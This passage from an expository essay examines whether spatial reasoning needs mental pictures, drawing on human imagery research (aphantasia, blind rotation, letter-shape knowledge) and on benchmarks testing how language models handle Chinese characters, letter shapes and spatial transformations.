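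Slezak (1991), in *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?*, objected that this did not refute Chambers and Reisberg. Slezak argued that Chambers and Reisberg's participants had to replace one meaningful interpretation with another, whereas a D on top of a J is only a geometric arrangement until someone sees the umbrella. Finke and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection and replied that "a D on its side with a J below" is itself an interpretation. Slezak's own experiment used silhouettes that look like one animal upright and a different one after a quarter turn. Fifteen people studied each silhouette for ten seconds and then imagined it turned. Nobody found the second animal in the first silhouette, and the success rate across all the silhouettes was about 35%. Many people described the turned duckling as "a duckling on its back".

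The 35% may overstate people's ability, because after the first silhouette they knew to look for a second animal while the silhouette was still on the screen. But Slezak showed the silhouettes in order from most to least suitable and gave no practice in rotation, so the complete failure on the first one is hard to interpret. The experiments suggest that mental images hold some geometry that people can reinterpret, especially when the figure is simple and they have built it themselves. Mental images are also poorer than drawings. On the 18 trials where the students assembled the figure correctly but did not name the intended object, they recognized it 15 times once they looked at their own drawing.

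*Beyond self-report* describes a logical objection that an image cannot add information, because people construct it from information they already have. But the same information can be easier to use in one format than in another. The instructions for the sailboat completely determine its shape, yet a reader may not notice the boat until the parts are in place. Xu and colleagues found with dense graphs that the format of a prompt matters for language models too.

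### A debate declared over

Kosslyn and others later looked for the depictive format in the brain. The early visual cortex, where the brain begins to process signals from the eyes, is laid out roughly like a map of the visual field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that looking at a triangle and visualizing one both produce a roughly triangular pattern of activity there. When Kosslyn and colleagues disrupted this region with magnetic pulses in 1999, people became slower at comparing striped patterns, whether they were looking at them or imagining them. This suggests that the activity contributes to the task and is not just a by-product.

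*Is visual imagery really visual?* (Farah, 1987) uses evidence from brain damage to argue that imagining and seeing share some representations. In 1978, Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked two patients who ignored things on their left to describe the cathedral square in Milan from memory. The patients left out buildings on the left. When they imagined standing at the opposite end, they named those buildings and left out the ones they had named before. This shows that they remembered the square from a point of view, but a fault in attention to one side could have the same effect in either format.

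Pearson and Kosslyn (2015), in *The heterogeneity of mental representation*, declared the debate over, concluding that people can use depictive representations as well as propositional ones. *Mental Imagery*, a review by Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues (2015), likewise describes visual imagery as depictive and says it works like a weak form of perception.

Others remain unconvinced. A 2021 meta-analysis by Alfredo Spagna and colleagues found that visual imagery engaged the left fusiform gyrus but not the early visual cortex, which comes earlier in the visual pathway. Some patients with damage to the early visual cortex can still visualize. Pylyshyn argued that a map-like layout in the brain doesn't show that thinking uses it, and that a flat map is poorly suited to the rotations in depth that Shepard and Metzler studied.

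The question itself may also be unclear. Philosophers define a depictive format in several ways, and imagery may satisfy one definition and not another. Under one definition, a format is depictive if it represents magnitudes with other magnitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers imagery clearly depictive in this sense, but doubts that the original debate was substantive. It also cites a 2003 survey in which researchers with vivid imagery tended to favor the depictive side, while those with weaker imagery tended to favor the propositional side.

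Pearson and Kosslyn conclude only that people can use a depictive format. Much of this criticism doesn't refute that claim, but the claim doesn't imply that any particular task requires such a format.

### People who report no images

Some people cannot picture an R at all. Monzel, Keidel and Reuter (2021), in *Imagine, and you will find*, define aphantasia as "a state of reduced or absent voluntary imagery". The neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. In 2010, Zeman's group had described MX, a man who suddenly lost the ability to visualize. He still performed normally on standard tests of visual memory and imagery. He could do mental rotation tasks accurately, but his response times didn't rise with the angle in the usual way, which suggests he used a different method.

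Studies of larger groups have had similar results. Lachlan Kay, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson reported in 2024 that people with aphantasia were slower but more accurate at mental rotation than people with typical imagery, and linked this to different strategies. In a 2021 study by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues, 61 people with aphantasia and 52 people with typical imagery drew rooms from memory. Those with aphantasia drew fewer objects and used less color, but they placed the objects as accurately as the others did.

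Bainbridge's result makes sense if imagining where things are and how they move (spatial imagery) is separate from imagining how things look (object imagery). This distinction is older than the word aphantasia. Byrne asked colleagues to say, without looking, how many desks were in the room they shared. They all reported going around the room in their minds, but some said they saw nothing. Byrne also mentions brain-damaged patients who could no longer call up the streets of their neighborhood but could still describe a spouse's appearance.

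Byrne separated memory for where things are from memory for how they look by adapting Brooks's method to lists of words. Pointing interfered with recall when people had learned the words in a spatial arrangement, but how easily they could picture each word did not predict the interference. The interference disappeared when Byrne gave people an answer sheet laid out like the arrangement they had learned. So at least in these experiments, pointing competed with memory for location rather than appearance.

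Kosslyn's theory includes both spatial images, which *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* describes as configurations of points in space, and more picture-like visual images. Tracing the corners of a block F mainly requires spatial imagery, while recalling whether the leg of an R is straight or curved in Garamond requires knowing how the letter looks. Deciding whether a letter has an Euler path requires even less spatial detail than tracing, since only the connections between strokes matter.

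Another possible explanation of these results is that people with aphantasia form images without being aware of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on mental imagery defines it by its function, as perceptual representation that sensory input does not directly trigger. By this definition, if the early visual cortex represents a triangle while the eyes are closed, that counts as imagery whether or not the person experiences anything. Perception can be unconscious, so imagery presumably can be too. Reports may also mislead because people use different words for similar experiences. Schwarzkopf (2024) describes people who say they don't "see" their images but may still have a clear visual representation of something such as a face.

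The hypothesis of unconscious images needs evidence other than success at the task, because otherwise no result would count against it. Brain scans can provide some of this evidence. Shuai Chang and colleagues reported in 2025 that activity in the early visual cortex of people with aphantasia revealed which pattern they were trying to imagine. But this activity was less similar to the activity during actual seeing than it was in other people, so if these are images, they may be of an unusual kind. Monzel and colleagues found that imagining an object did not guide the attention of people with aphantasia in a visual search, which would be surprising if they had ordinary images and failed to notice them. Aphantasia probably has several causes, so unconscious images may explain some cases and not others.

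### Rotation by touch

People blind from birth have never seen an object turn. In 1976 Gloria Marmor and Larry Zaback asked early-blind people to compare two shapes by touch and judge whether they were the same or mirror images. Like Shepard and Metzler's participants, they took longer when the difference in angle was larger, though they were slower and made more errors than blindfolded sighted people. Two years later, Patricia Carpenter and Peter Eisenberg asked people blind from birth to feel a single letter at various angles and judge whether it was normal or reversed. These participants also took longer the further the letter was turned from upright.

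These results are strong evidence that mental rotation doesn't require visual experience. They don't rule out a depictive format, in which parts of the representation stand for parts of the object, because a map of space built through touch could also have that format. They also don't rule out a role for the visual cortex, which remains largely intact in most blind people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, touch and sound can activate the visual cortex, and that activity counts as visual imagery. Someone who defines imagery by experience could say the same rotation involves no visual images.

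### From people to models

The argument against text-trained models can now be set out in full:

1. Answering questions about spatial procedures requires mental pictures.
2. A text-trained model has no mental pictures.
3. Therefore, a text-trained model cannot answer such questions.

The conclusion follows if "mental pictures" means the same thing in both premises, but it is hard to find a meaning that makes both true. If it means conscious visual images, the premise that models lack them is plausible, although nobody has a test that would settle it. But the premise that the tasks need them conflicts with the evidence from people with aphantasia and people born blind. Defenders could reply that these people have unconscious images. "Mental pictures" would then mean an internal format, and showing that a model lacks them would require evidence about the format of its activations.

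If "mental pictures" means representations in a depictive format, the first premise is still false for many of these tasks. We can check whether an Euler path exists by counting labels, rotate a figure with the formulas above, and describe the block F with ten pairs of numbers. The weaker premise that some tasks are much easier with a picture is more plausible. Noticing an unexpected umbrella is probably one such task, as the students' success with their own drawings suggests. But this premise implies only that certain tasks will be harder for a model without pictures.

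The second premise is also less obvious than it looks when it concerns format. A model's activations are lists of numbers, but so is the array that Kosslyn used as a model of the visual buffer. Whether the activations are depictive depends on whether the model uses them in a way that treats nearby positions in a figure as nearby. Training on text without images doesn't guarantee this, but it doesn't rule it out either.

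Success doesn't show that a model has mental pictures, either. A correct answer about the block F could come from coordinates, a memorized description or a picture-like array. A human-like pattern of effort would not settle the question. If a model writes more reasoning tokens when it has to rotate a letter further, it might be turning the letter in small steps, or it might be imitating how people write about larger rotations. Pylyshyn's objection about tacit knowledge is especially serious here because a model's training text may well include descriptions of mental rotation and of these experiments.

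The human evidence establishes that people can reason well about space without reporting mental pictures. It also offers experimental designs that can be used with models, such as asking for a guess after every step, or using a figure whose final shape isn't named in the instructions. It cannot show that text alone is enough to learn about space, because people with aphantasia can usually see, and people born blind learn about space by touching things and moving around. The brain evidence applies least to models, since a language model has no visual cortex to scan. However, a model's activations are easier to examine than a brain, because researchers can record every one of them and change any they choose.

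## Do models know what letters and characters look like?

To rotate or trace a letter, a model needs to know what parts the letter has, how they fit together and how many strokes it takes. Chinese characters are a good test of this knowledge. There are tens of thousands, many so rare that little text discusses them, and testers can check answers against the strokes recorded in dictionaries.

The character 花 ("flower") has 艹 on top, which hints at the meaning (herbs), and 化 below, which hints at the pronunciation. It takes seven strokes. Chinese dictionaries sort strokes into five types, and in those terms the order is horizontal, vertical, vertical, left-falling, vertical, left-falling, bent.

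### Parts, layout and strokes

Wu, Stratos and Xu (2024), in *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters*, collected visual information on 14,648 characters, more than a third of them hardly ever used. They set models four tasks: choosing a character's layout from eight types, such as left-right or top-bottom; listing a character's parts in order; naming a character from its parts; and counting a character's strokes and giving their types in sequence.

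The table shows some of the results. F1, scored from 0 to 100, combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. GPT-3.5 is text-trained, and the other models are multimodal. The bottom row shows the score for always giving the most common answer.

| Model and prompt | Layout (F1) | First part (% right) | Second part (% right) | Stroke count (average error) | Stroke sequence (F1) |
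|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, text | 15.4 | 52.1 | 4.3 | 2.17 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4, text | 35.4 | 57.9 | 6.3 | 1.99 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4, image | 23.3 | 10.2 | 0.4 | 1.64 | 22.0 |
| Claude 3, text | 23.7 | 70.0 | 5.6 | 1.32 | 22.9 |
| Claude 3, image | 23.7 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 1.22 | 19.6 |
| Ernie-4, image | 54.3 | 41.0 | 34.2 | 1.78 | 30.9 |
| Commonest answer | 52.9 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 3.12 | 0.0 |

These models are long out of date, but their errors are still informative. From text alone, GPT-4 named the right character from its parts 38.8% of the time, and its stroke counts were off by about two on average. The characters in the collection average 11.5 strokes, so GPT-4 could roughly estimate how complex each one was. It could have done this without any information about shape, since common characters tend to be simpler and a model can learn from text which characters are common.

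GPT-4 had almost no knowledge of stroke order. It named the correct type for the first, second and third strokes 27.0%, 21.2% and 22.0% of the time, respectively. Picking one of the five types at random would be right 20% of the time, and always choosing the most common type for each position would have scored higher than GPT-4 on all three. These scores are slightly inflated because Wu and colleagues ran every task five times and kept the best run.

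### Why the first part is easiest

GPT-4 identified the first part of a character about nine times as often as the second, and Claude 3 about twelve times as often. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models were relying on meaning. The first part often indicates what kind of thing the character refers to, so a model that has learned from ordinary text that 花 means "flower" can guess that it starts with the part for herbs. GPT-3.5 scored 52.1% without being trained on images, which shows that a model can do this without such training.

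The second part more often hints at the sound. Models know modern pronunciations well. In *Phun-Bench* (2026), a test of Chinese phonology, all but the smallest language model generally gave pronunciations more accurately than people did. But many parts share a sound, so pronunciation probably narrows the choice less than meaning does.

The marking may also exaggerate the drop. A model that splits the 化 in 花 into two halves gives a defensible answer, but its second part no longer matches the answer key. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ernie-4, from the Chinese company Baidu, got 34.2% of second parts right when given pictures, though on a sample of only 100 characters.

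A model can also get clues about a character's layout from its Unicode number. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code number, groups Chinese characters by one of their parts and then by the number of remaining strokes, so neighbors such as 什, 仁 and 仇 tend to have the same layout. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 further on several versions of the layout task, each of which replaced the characters with a different kind of code. It reached 39.8% with Unicode numbers and 43.8% with full stroke sequences, but only 13.9% with pronunciations. A model can use this information about form, like the spelling clues that Sato and Sasano found in tokenizers, without representing any shape.

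### Pictures did not always help

Giving GPT-4 and Claude 3 a picture of the character improved their stroke counts slightly, but their accuracy on the first part fell to around 10%. GPT-3.5's accuracy also fell after two changes that didn't involve pictures, to about 5% when Wu and colleagues asked it to reason step by step and to about 4% after further training. A problem with the form of the answers, or with how the researchers extracted them, might explain all three drops better than poor vision.

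Ernie-4 and Kimi, another bilingual Chinese-English model, did better with pictures, and their mistakes are easier to interpret. They often misread dense characters as more common ones that looked similar, and confused characters that differed by a single stroke, usually picking the more common one. They seem to have recognized the character first and then recalled facts about it, which works for familiar characters but fails on rare or altered ones.

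A model can learn layout well from pictures. PIXEL, a small model that receives text as images, had been trained only on English, but after further training on Chinese layouts it scored 84.6, well above every other model in the study.

### Newer tests of text prompts

*EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025) tested eleven open models on splitting Chinese characters into their parts. The best score was 16.4%, from the text-trained Qwen 2.5 32B, which combined parts into the right character 22.8% of the time. The paper left out a task on splitting characters into strokes because early results were so poor.

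The models did much better when asked whether a character contained a given part. Gemma 2 9B, which is also text-trained, scored highest on this task, at 81.1%, but split no characters correctly. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess, and a character's meaning can hint at its parts. As Edman and colleagues point out, 木 ("tree") is probably easy to find in 樟 ("camphor tree"), while the other part, 章 ("chapter"), is unrelated to the character's meaning.

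A Korean syllable such as 둘 is a block of letters, here ㄷ, ㅜ and ㄹ, each of which stands for a sound. The best model split 66.4% of these blocks correctly, about four times the best score for Chinese. Edman and colleagues suggest that this is because the Korean writing system is simpler or because its blocks appear split in text more often. Both scripts arrange the parts of a character spatially, but splitting a Korean block amounts to spelling the syllable, which isn't true of splitting a Chinese character.

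*AncientBench* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small text-trained models on ancient Chinese characters, with four options per question. People averaged 76.7% on questions about the parts of characters, and the best model scored 53.0%. On word meanings, the best model did better than people, scoring 69.7% to their 38.3%. The human figures are rough because each participant answered only ten questions about parts, some of which concerned what a part means. Some ancient characters had no computer code until the researchers assigned one, so the models could not have learned anything about those codes in training.

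Further training on written facts about ancient characters raised one of these models from 42.7% to 50.8% on the questions about parts, so some of the gap came from missing facts that text can supply. None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026.

### Characters that a model cannot tell apart

When a character is in a model's vocabulary, it is hard to know whether the model works out the character's parts or recalls them. *CNM-BERT* (Wu and Yan, 2026) used characters missing from the vocabulary of BERT, a family of small text-trained models that classify text rather than write it. A standard BERT replaces every such character with the same "unknown" symbol, so it has nothing specific to recall.

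CNM-BERT also receives a description of how each character is composed. For 晚 ("evening"), the description is a symbol for a left-right layout followed by the two parts, 日 and 免. Wu and Yan trained this model and several others on part of Wu and colleagues' collection, then tested them on the rest.

| Model | What it receives besides or instead of a token | Layout, ordinary test (F1) | Layout, unknown characters (F1) | Stroke count, unknown characters (average error) |
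|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-wwm-ext | Nothing | 88.6 | 12.4 | 2.10 |
| SubChar-Pinyin | Pronunciation | 88.9 | 32.7 | 1.46 |
| SubChar-Wubi | Typing code based on shape | 89.7 | 65.2 | 1.10 |
| ChineseBERT | Picture and pronunciation | 90.8 | 66.2 | 0.75 |
| CNM-BERT | Parts and layout | 92.1 | 76.0 | 1.05 |

The drop from 88.6 to 12.4 shows how completely the standard model depended on knowing the individual character, but that failure was guaranteed because the same symbol stood for every unknown character. CNM-BERT's success also needs to be read cautiously, because the description it receives contains the layout, which is very nearly the answer. Wu and Yan also acknowledge that their source for the descriptions may overlap with the answer key. The result shows that a model can use the composition of an unknown character when given it, but not that a model can work out the composition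 itself.

In another experiment, a model given the parts of characters without their layout scored 58.3 on unknown characters. Many parts usually occupy the same position, so a list of parts already gives a good deal of information about the layout. Adding the layout itself raised the score by almost 18 points. ChineseBERT did best on strokes, presumably because a picture shows strokes that a list of parts leaves out.

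Wu and Yan conclude that larger models cannot close this gap, because the information is lost before the model receives it. That is true when unfamiliar characters are all replaced with the same "unknown" symbol. But many current models break an unfamiliar character into smaller units derived from its code number. These units keep different characters distinct and, because of how Unicode is ordered, carry hints about shape.

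On the ordinary test, BERT, a small text-trained model, scored an F1 of 88.6 at identifying the layout of characters it had not been trained to classify. GPT-4 scored 35.4 when asked directly in another study, but the comparison is loose because the samples differed and only BERT had practice at the task. Still, the number lists that BERT had learned for those characters from ordinary text must have contained clues to their layout. Meaning is again a likely clue, since characters about water often have the water part on the left. A model can thus contain information about form that it doesn't produce when asked.

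### H-Test and the problem of asking

Researchers disagree about the same issue in English. Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, argue that text-trained models cannot learn how language looks and sounds. In their example, ChatGPT correctly describes an H as two vertical lines joined by a horizontal one, then denies that the letter's top and bottom halves match.

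The H-Test benchmark has ten tasks. In each, a model receives 50 sentences or words labeled A or B and must label new ones without being told the rule. In one task, the A sentences contain a word in capitals or a stray capital letter, and in others they end with a punctuation mark or repeat a word. Six text-trained models averaged between 45% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. People scored 100%. Larger versions of the same models did no better, more examples made little difference, and step-by-step reasoning usually lowered the scores. Training GPT-3.5 on 1,000 further examples per task brought no significant improvement either.

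Critics objected that the models had the relevant knowledge and the test failed to draw it out. One of them showed that Mistral 7B, a small open model, represents tokens that begin with a capital letter differently from those that don't. The benchmark's makers replied that a model can have a representation without using it to solve a task. Both points are reasonable, but the reply weakens the original claim, because a model that represents capital letters without using that information has still learned the difference from text.

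The design of H-Test makes this hard to resolve. Lee and Lim avoided direct questions, such as whether a sentence starts with a vowel, because a model could answer them from memorized facts about spelling. Each task therefore also tests whether a model can discover a rule from examples. Some of the rules also have little to do with appearance. For example, a repeated word usually produces repeated tokens, so a model that misses the repetition has missed information that was in its input.

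Later models did much better. Claude 3 Opus averaged 76.2% and GPT-4o 75.0%, with GPT-4o reaching 94% on palindromes. Both are multimodal, but vision alone does not seem to be enough, since LLaVA, an open model with vision added, scored only 54.9%. Lee and Lim could not identify the cause of the improvement, and critics thought that model size alone might explain it.

Edman and colleagues' English results point to a different obstacle. Llama 3.3, a text-trained model, spelled words correctly 99.5% of the time but succeeded only 13.5% of the time when asked to insert a letter after every occurrence of another letter. Replacing each Latin letter with an Amharic one raised the insertion score to 98.6%, although Llama had no more visual information about Amharic letters than about Latin ones. The replacement broke the text into smaller tokens and removed Llama's tendency to turn the result back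 into a real English word. Both changes seem to have mattered, since smaller tokens alone raised the score only to 20.9%.

These tasks concern spelling and punctuation much more than the shapes of letters. *Reading ≠ Seeing* comes closer to the question. Most of the multimodal models it tested could tell a typeface with serifs from one whose letters all have equal width, but not Arial from Helvetica. Those two differ in details that many people would also miss, such as the leg of the R, which is straight in Arial and curved in Helvetica.

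### The g that readers cannot write

People know less about the shapes of letters than they think. Most printed text uses a lowercase g with two closed loops, one above the other, and a small stroke at the top right. In handwriting, people usually make a single loop with a hook below it. Kluger (2018), in *Almost Nobody Can Write This Letter of the Alphabet Correctly*, describes a study by Kimberly Wong and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, who found the two-loop form in 97% of a sample of adult books and 74% of children's picture books.

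Wong and colleagues asked 38 adults which letters have two lowercase printed forms. Two people named g, and only one person could write its two-loop form correctly. According to ScienceAlert, nearly half still showed no knowledge of this form after the experimenters told them that g has two forms. Sixteen other people read a paragraph and said aloud each of its 14 words containing the two-loop g. Immediately afterwards, the experimenters asked them to write the g they had just seen. Half wrote the handwritten form, and only one person wrote the two-loop form correctly.

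Writing is harder than recognizing, so the last experiment asked 25 people to choose the correct g from four versions. Seven (28%) chose correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But 56% chose the same wrong version, with the lower half reversed, so they weren't guessing at random. They had apparently learned that the letter has two loops without learning which way the lower one turns.

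In AAU's *You Probably Don't Know All of Your Letters*, the researchers' explanation is that people learn most letter shapes partly by writing them, and schools don't teach the two-loop g. Without writing a letter, readers may learn only the features that distinguish it from other letters. No other letter looks like a reversed two-loop g, so they can read it without knowing which way it faces.

The printed a, with an arch over its loop, complicates the explanation. Many schools don't teach that form either, yet 22 of the 38 adults mentioned it and all 22 drew it correctly. Kluger suggests that its simpler design leaves less to confuse. *Poor Letter-Shape Knowledge Among Skilled Readers Despite Significant Visual Exposure* (Moran and Sullivan, 2021) found that 17 mothers recalled and wrote the two-loop g better than 60 high school students. Different schooling could explain the gap, but so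 could the mothers' extra decades of reading.

The g study shows that people can see a shape every day for years and still be unable to describe or draw it. All these people could read the letter, so failing to describe a shape is weak evidence that someone has no information about it. The same caution applies to a model that answers questions about glyphs badly, but a tester needs separate evidence that the model has the information, such as a probe or success on a related task.

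Unlike human readers, a text-trained model has never been shown the two-loop g, but typography manuals describe the letter and name its parts: the bowl, link, loop and ear. By repeating that description, a model could list the parts better than most readers. To test whether it can do more than repeat the description, a tester could give it the four versions of the letter as unlabeled coordinates and ask which one is correct.

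## Can models transform and draw shapes by reasoning in words?

A model that can list the parts of a letter may still fail to rotate the letter, cut it or join it to another. In these tasks, each step depends on the result of the previous one, so an early mistake spoils the later steps. Finke and colleagues gave people such tasks in the 1980s, and *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) adapted them for language models. The best models outscored people. McCarty and Morales conclude that language alone may be enough for a task that psychologists had thought required mental pictures.

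### Sixty objects built from letters

Each of McCarty and Morales's 60 instruction sets describes a figure in two to four steps and asks what it looks like. Twelve come from Finke and colleagues, with clearer wording. McCarty and Morales wrote the other 48 so that they could not have been in the models' training data. One set starts with two capital Bs side by side. The steps are to mirror the left B, lay the two vertical lines on top of each other, and put a small v on top, which makes a butterfly. Another set puts three touching o's above a v, which could be balloons, a bunch of flowers or an ice cream.

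The 100 human participants each heard 15 of the sets as recordings, because seeing a printed letter might have influenced the shape they imagined. They could replay the recordings but were not allowed to draw. The models received the instructions as text.

Many figures have more than one reasonable name, so the answers needed grading. A separate group of 376 people rated how well each answer matched a drawing of the finished figure, from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Completely"). These raters gave high marks to literal answers, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d, even when the instructions said not to. McCarty and Morales therefore rated every answer too, and their ratings make up half of each final grade. They knew which object each figure was meant to be, which could have made them harsher on reasonable alternatives. But they rated a list of distinct answers, so "umbrella" should get the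 same grade whether a person or a model gave it.

| Who answered | How | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|
| People | In their heads | 2.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | High reasoning setting | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | High reasoning setting | 3.35 |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 2.97 |
| GPT-5 | Low | 2.53 |
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 2.04 |
| o3 | High reasoning setting | 3.13 |
| o3 | High, generating images along the way | 2.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | With reasoning | 2.65 |
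| Qwen 3 VL | Default settings | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | Default settings | 1.58 |

All the models in the table are multimodal except Qwen 3, which is text-trained. The paper lists o3 among the models that beat people, but o3's lead is not statistically significant by the paper's own threshold of 0.0028 (p = 0.0067). The p-values for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are far below that threshold.

### The umbrella in coordinates

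One of the twelve older sets asks the reader to imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom center. A model can work this out by writing down a few points. Suppose the straight side of the D runs from (0,0) to (0,4) and its curve bulges out as far as (2,2). A quarter turn to the left moves every point (x, y) to (−y, x):

```
one end of the straight side     (0,0)  ->  (0,0)
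other end of the straight side   (0,4)  ->  (-4,0)
furthest point of the curve      (2,2)  ->  (-2,2)
```

The straight side now lies flat, and the curve rises above it to a height of 2. The middle of the flat side is at (−2,0), so the top of the J goes there. Its stem runs down to about (−2,−3), and its hook curls to the left. Together, the shapes form an umbrella, with a dome on top and a hooked handle below.

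If the model had turned the D to the right by mistake, the curve would have reached down to (2,−2), below the flat side, and the J would have hung from a bowl. Anyone reading the model's written steps could find the error.

Writing the points down helps because each line follows from the one before by a small calculation, so the model never has to get from "D, left, J" to "umbrella" in a single step. GPT-5's scores rose from 2.04 to 3.35 as the reasoning setting went up, which fits this explanation. But the scores don't show what the extra reasoning tokens contained, and the model could also have used them to think of more objects that the figure might resemble.

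The three points fit a triangle as well as a D, so the working also has to record that the line is curved. The instructions don't give the size of the J either, and a very tall one would make the figure look more like a walking stick. Leaving out sizes is a source of error. McCarty and Morales (2026), in *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, describe a balloon with a string and a bow that can pass for a stick person if the proportions are wrong.

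The final step, recognizing the shape as an umbrella, also requires more than arithmetic on the coordinates. The model has to connect a dome and a hook with that object. It could learn this connection from text, since people often describe umbrellas in those terms.

In a fairly ordinary sense of the word, a simulation works through a series of states, each computed from the last, that match the states of the thing it represents. The working above simulates the procedure in this sense, because it goes through three such states: the upright D, the turned D, and the turned D with a J. It doesn't simulate the turning motion, because the formula gives the turned D directly. A model could also simulate the motion by computing the D's position every ten degrees, but this would take far more text and give the same answer.

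In *The Missing Root*, Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) regard working out positions in words as a shortcut that bypasses real spatial representation. In their example, a language model can work out "verbally" that a triangle at −0.6 ends up at 0.2 after moving 0.8 to the right. As an alternative, they add a separate memory to Qwen3-1.7B, a small text-trained model, to hold each object's position, angle, size and outline. The model cannot look back at the earlier text when it answers.

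Such a memory keeps the whole outline instead of a few chosen points, and it avoids the errors a model can make when it copies out numbers repeatedly. But it also consists of numbers, and it moves the triangle by adding 0.8 to −0.6. The two methods seem to differ in how much of the shape they keep and how reliably they keep it, but that difference does not clearly make one spatial and the other merely verbal.

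All this assumes that the written coordinates affect the answer. A model might instead write them out and then answer from memory. One check is to change a coordinate partway through and see whether the answer changes to match.

### Did language alone suffice?

The claim that language alone is enough could mean that a model can solve these problems by working in text, or that it can learn about shapes from text alone. The experiment is good evidence that working in text is enough for some models. It is much weaker evidence that models can learn about shapes from text alone, because the models that beat people were multimodal and their makers have not fully disclosed how they trained them.

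Text-trained models would be the proper test of whether a model can learn this from text, and they did badly. Qwen 3 had the lowest score of any model, and DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, also scored below people. Training on images was not enough either, since Qwen 3 VL did not do better than Qwen 3 by a statistically significant margin. The open models may have been weaker overall, so their failure doesn't show that text cannot teach a model to do this.

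McCarty and Morales consider three explanations for the models' success: reasoning in a propositional format, doing so with help from image training, and manipulating something like pictures. They doubt the pictorial explanation because image generators make many mistakes when they combine shapes. This argument is weak for o3 because the images came from GPT-image-1, a separate model whose mistakes provide little evidence about the format of o3's activations.

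Training on images can affect how a model answers text-only questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, removed the part of a model's activations that best separates images from text. In Chameleon-7B, a multimodal model, this cut accuracy on text-only navigation problems by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logic problems rose slightly. The same change lowered accuracy by only 2 points in LLaMA-7B, a comparable text-trained model. But in Qwen2.5-7B, which is also text-trained, removing a similar component hurt spatial answers much more than logic answers. Models can apparently develop something like this component without training on images.

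The comparison with people was also uneven, because the models could write out their intermediate steps while the participants had to hold the figure in their heads. The result shows that the best models do better than people when only the models can write things down. McCarty and Morales did not test people with pencil and paper, who might match or beat GPT-5.

McCarty and Morales also dropped one of the original controls, asking for a guess after every step. They asked only for the final answer, so a model might link a D and a J with an umbrella and ignore the rotation. Some of the new figures would be hard to guess this way, such as a computer mouse made from an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D. But several others make glasses or binoculars, which anyone might guess from two round letters. A stricter test would be to change one instruction, such as turning the D to the right, and check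 whether the model still answers "umbrella".

The human results do support the more general point that the task doesn't need vivid mental pictures. Participants who reported more vivid imagery did no better. The one person with the lowest possible imagery score had the fifth-highest grade of the 100, though a single case is weak evidence.

People and models can have similar average scores but work in different ways. McCarty and Morales found that people and models failed on different instruction sets. If the models had been doing what people do, we would expect the same sets to be hard for both. Different models also tended to give the same answer, while people's answers varied more.

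### Reading a layout and building one

o3's score fell from 3.13 to 2.77 when McCarty and Morales told it to generate an image, modify the image as instructed and use the result to answer. The scores of two weaker models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did not change significantly. An incorrect image may be worse than no image because the model then reasons from the mistake.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, found the same pattern with pictures made of keyboard characters, and were able to locate the problem. Their dataset describes how up to eight objects are arranged. A very simple case would be "The lamp is above the box. The cup is to the right of the box." The matching layout is

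```
lamp   .
box    cup
```

and a question might ask where the cup is relative to the lamp. The answer is below and to the right. Huang and colleagues tested whether models could draw the layout from the description, describe a layout they received, and answer questions with or without a layout. In the table, all figures are percentages, and all the models are text-trained except GPT-4.1.

| Model | Drawing the layout | Describing a layout | Answer from the description | Answer after drawing | Answer with the correct layout supplied |
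|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 | 85.8 | 83.8 | 92.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0 | 58.1 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 97.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.9 | 57.4 | 71.7 | 66.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.2 | 55.8 | 75.0 | 66.6 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3 30B, trained to draw | 67.9 | 53.5 | 82.2 | 79.1 | 84.9 |

Every model answered better when it was given a correct layout and worse when it had to draw one first. Correct layouts therefore help, but the models have trouble producing them. Huang and colleagues also conclude that models read layouts better than they build them. Scoring may explain part of that gap, because a drawing has to satisfy every relation in the description, whereas a model describing a layout can choose which relations to mention.

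gpt-oss-20b answered 93.3% of questions correctly from the description, but its drawings got fewer than half of the relations right. It must have kept track of the positions in some other way. It could have counted steps. For example, if the lamp is one step up from the box and the cup is one step to the right of the box, then the cup is one step down and one step to the right of the lamp. Failing to draw a layout is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't worked it out.

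Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3 30B to draw, using 4,000 descriptions paired with their layouts. Its drawing score rose from 29.2% to 67.9%. When it answered questions from the description without drawing anything, its accuracy also rose, from 75.0% to 82.2%. It improved on three other tests of spatial reasoning in text by 9.9, 17.0 and 43.3 percentage points.

The paper's results only partly support its claim that these gains come from building layouts rather than merely seeing them. Another copy of the model, trained to describe layouts instead of drawing them, got slightly worse at questions from the same dataset and lost 6.1 points on StepGame, which asks for directions after a chain of steps. But it gained 10.7 and 44.2 points on the other two tests, and on one of them it slightly outscored the copy trained to draw. Some of the improvement probably came from practice with spatial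 language of any kind.

### Letters as dots and curves

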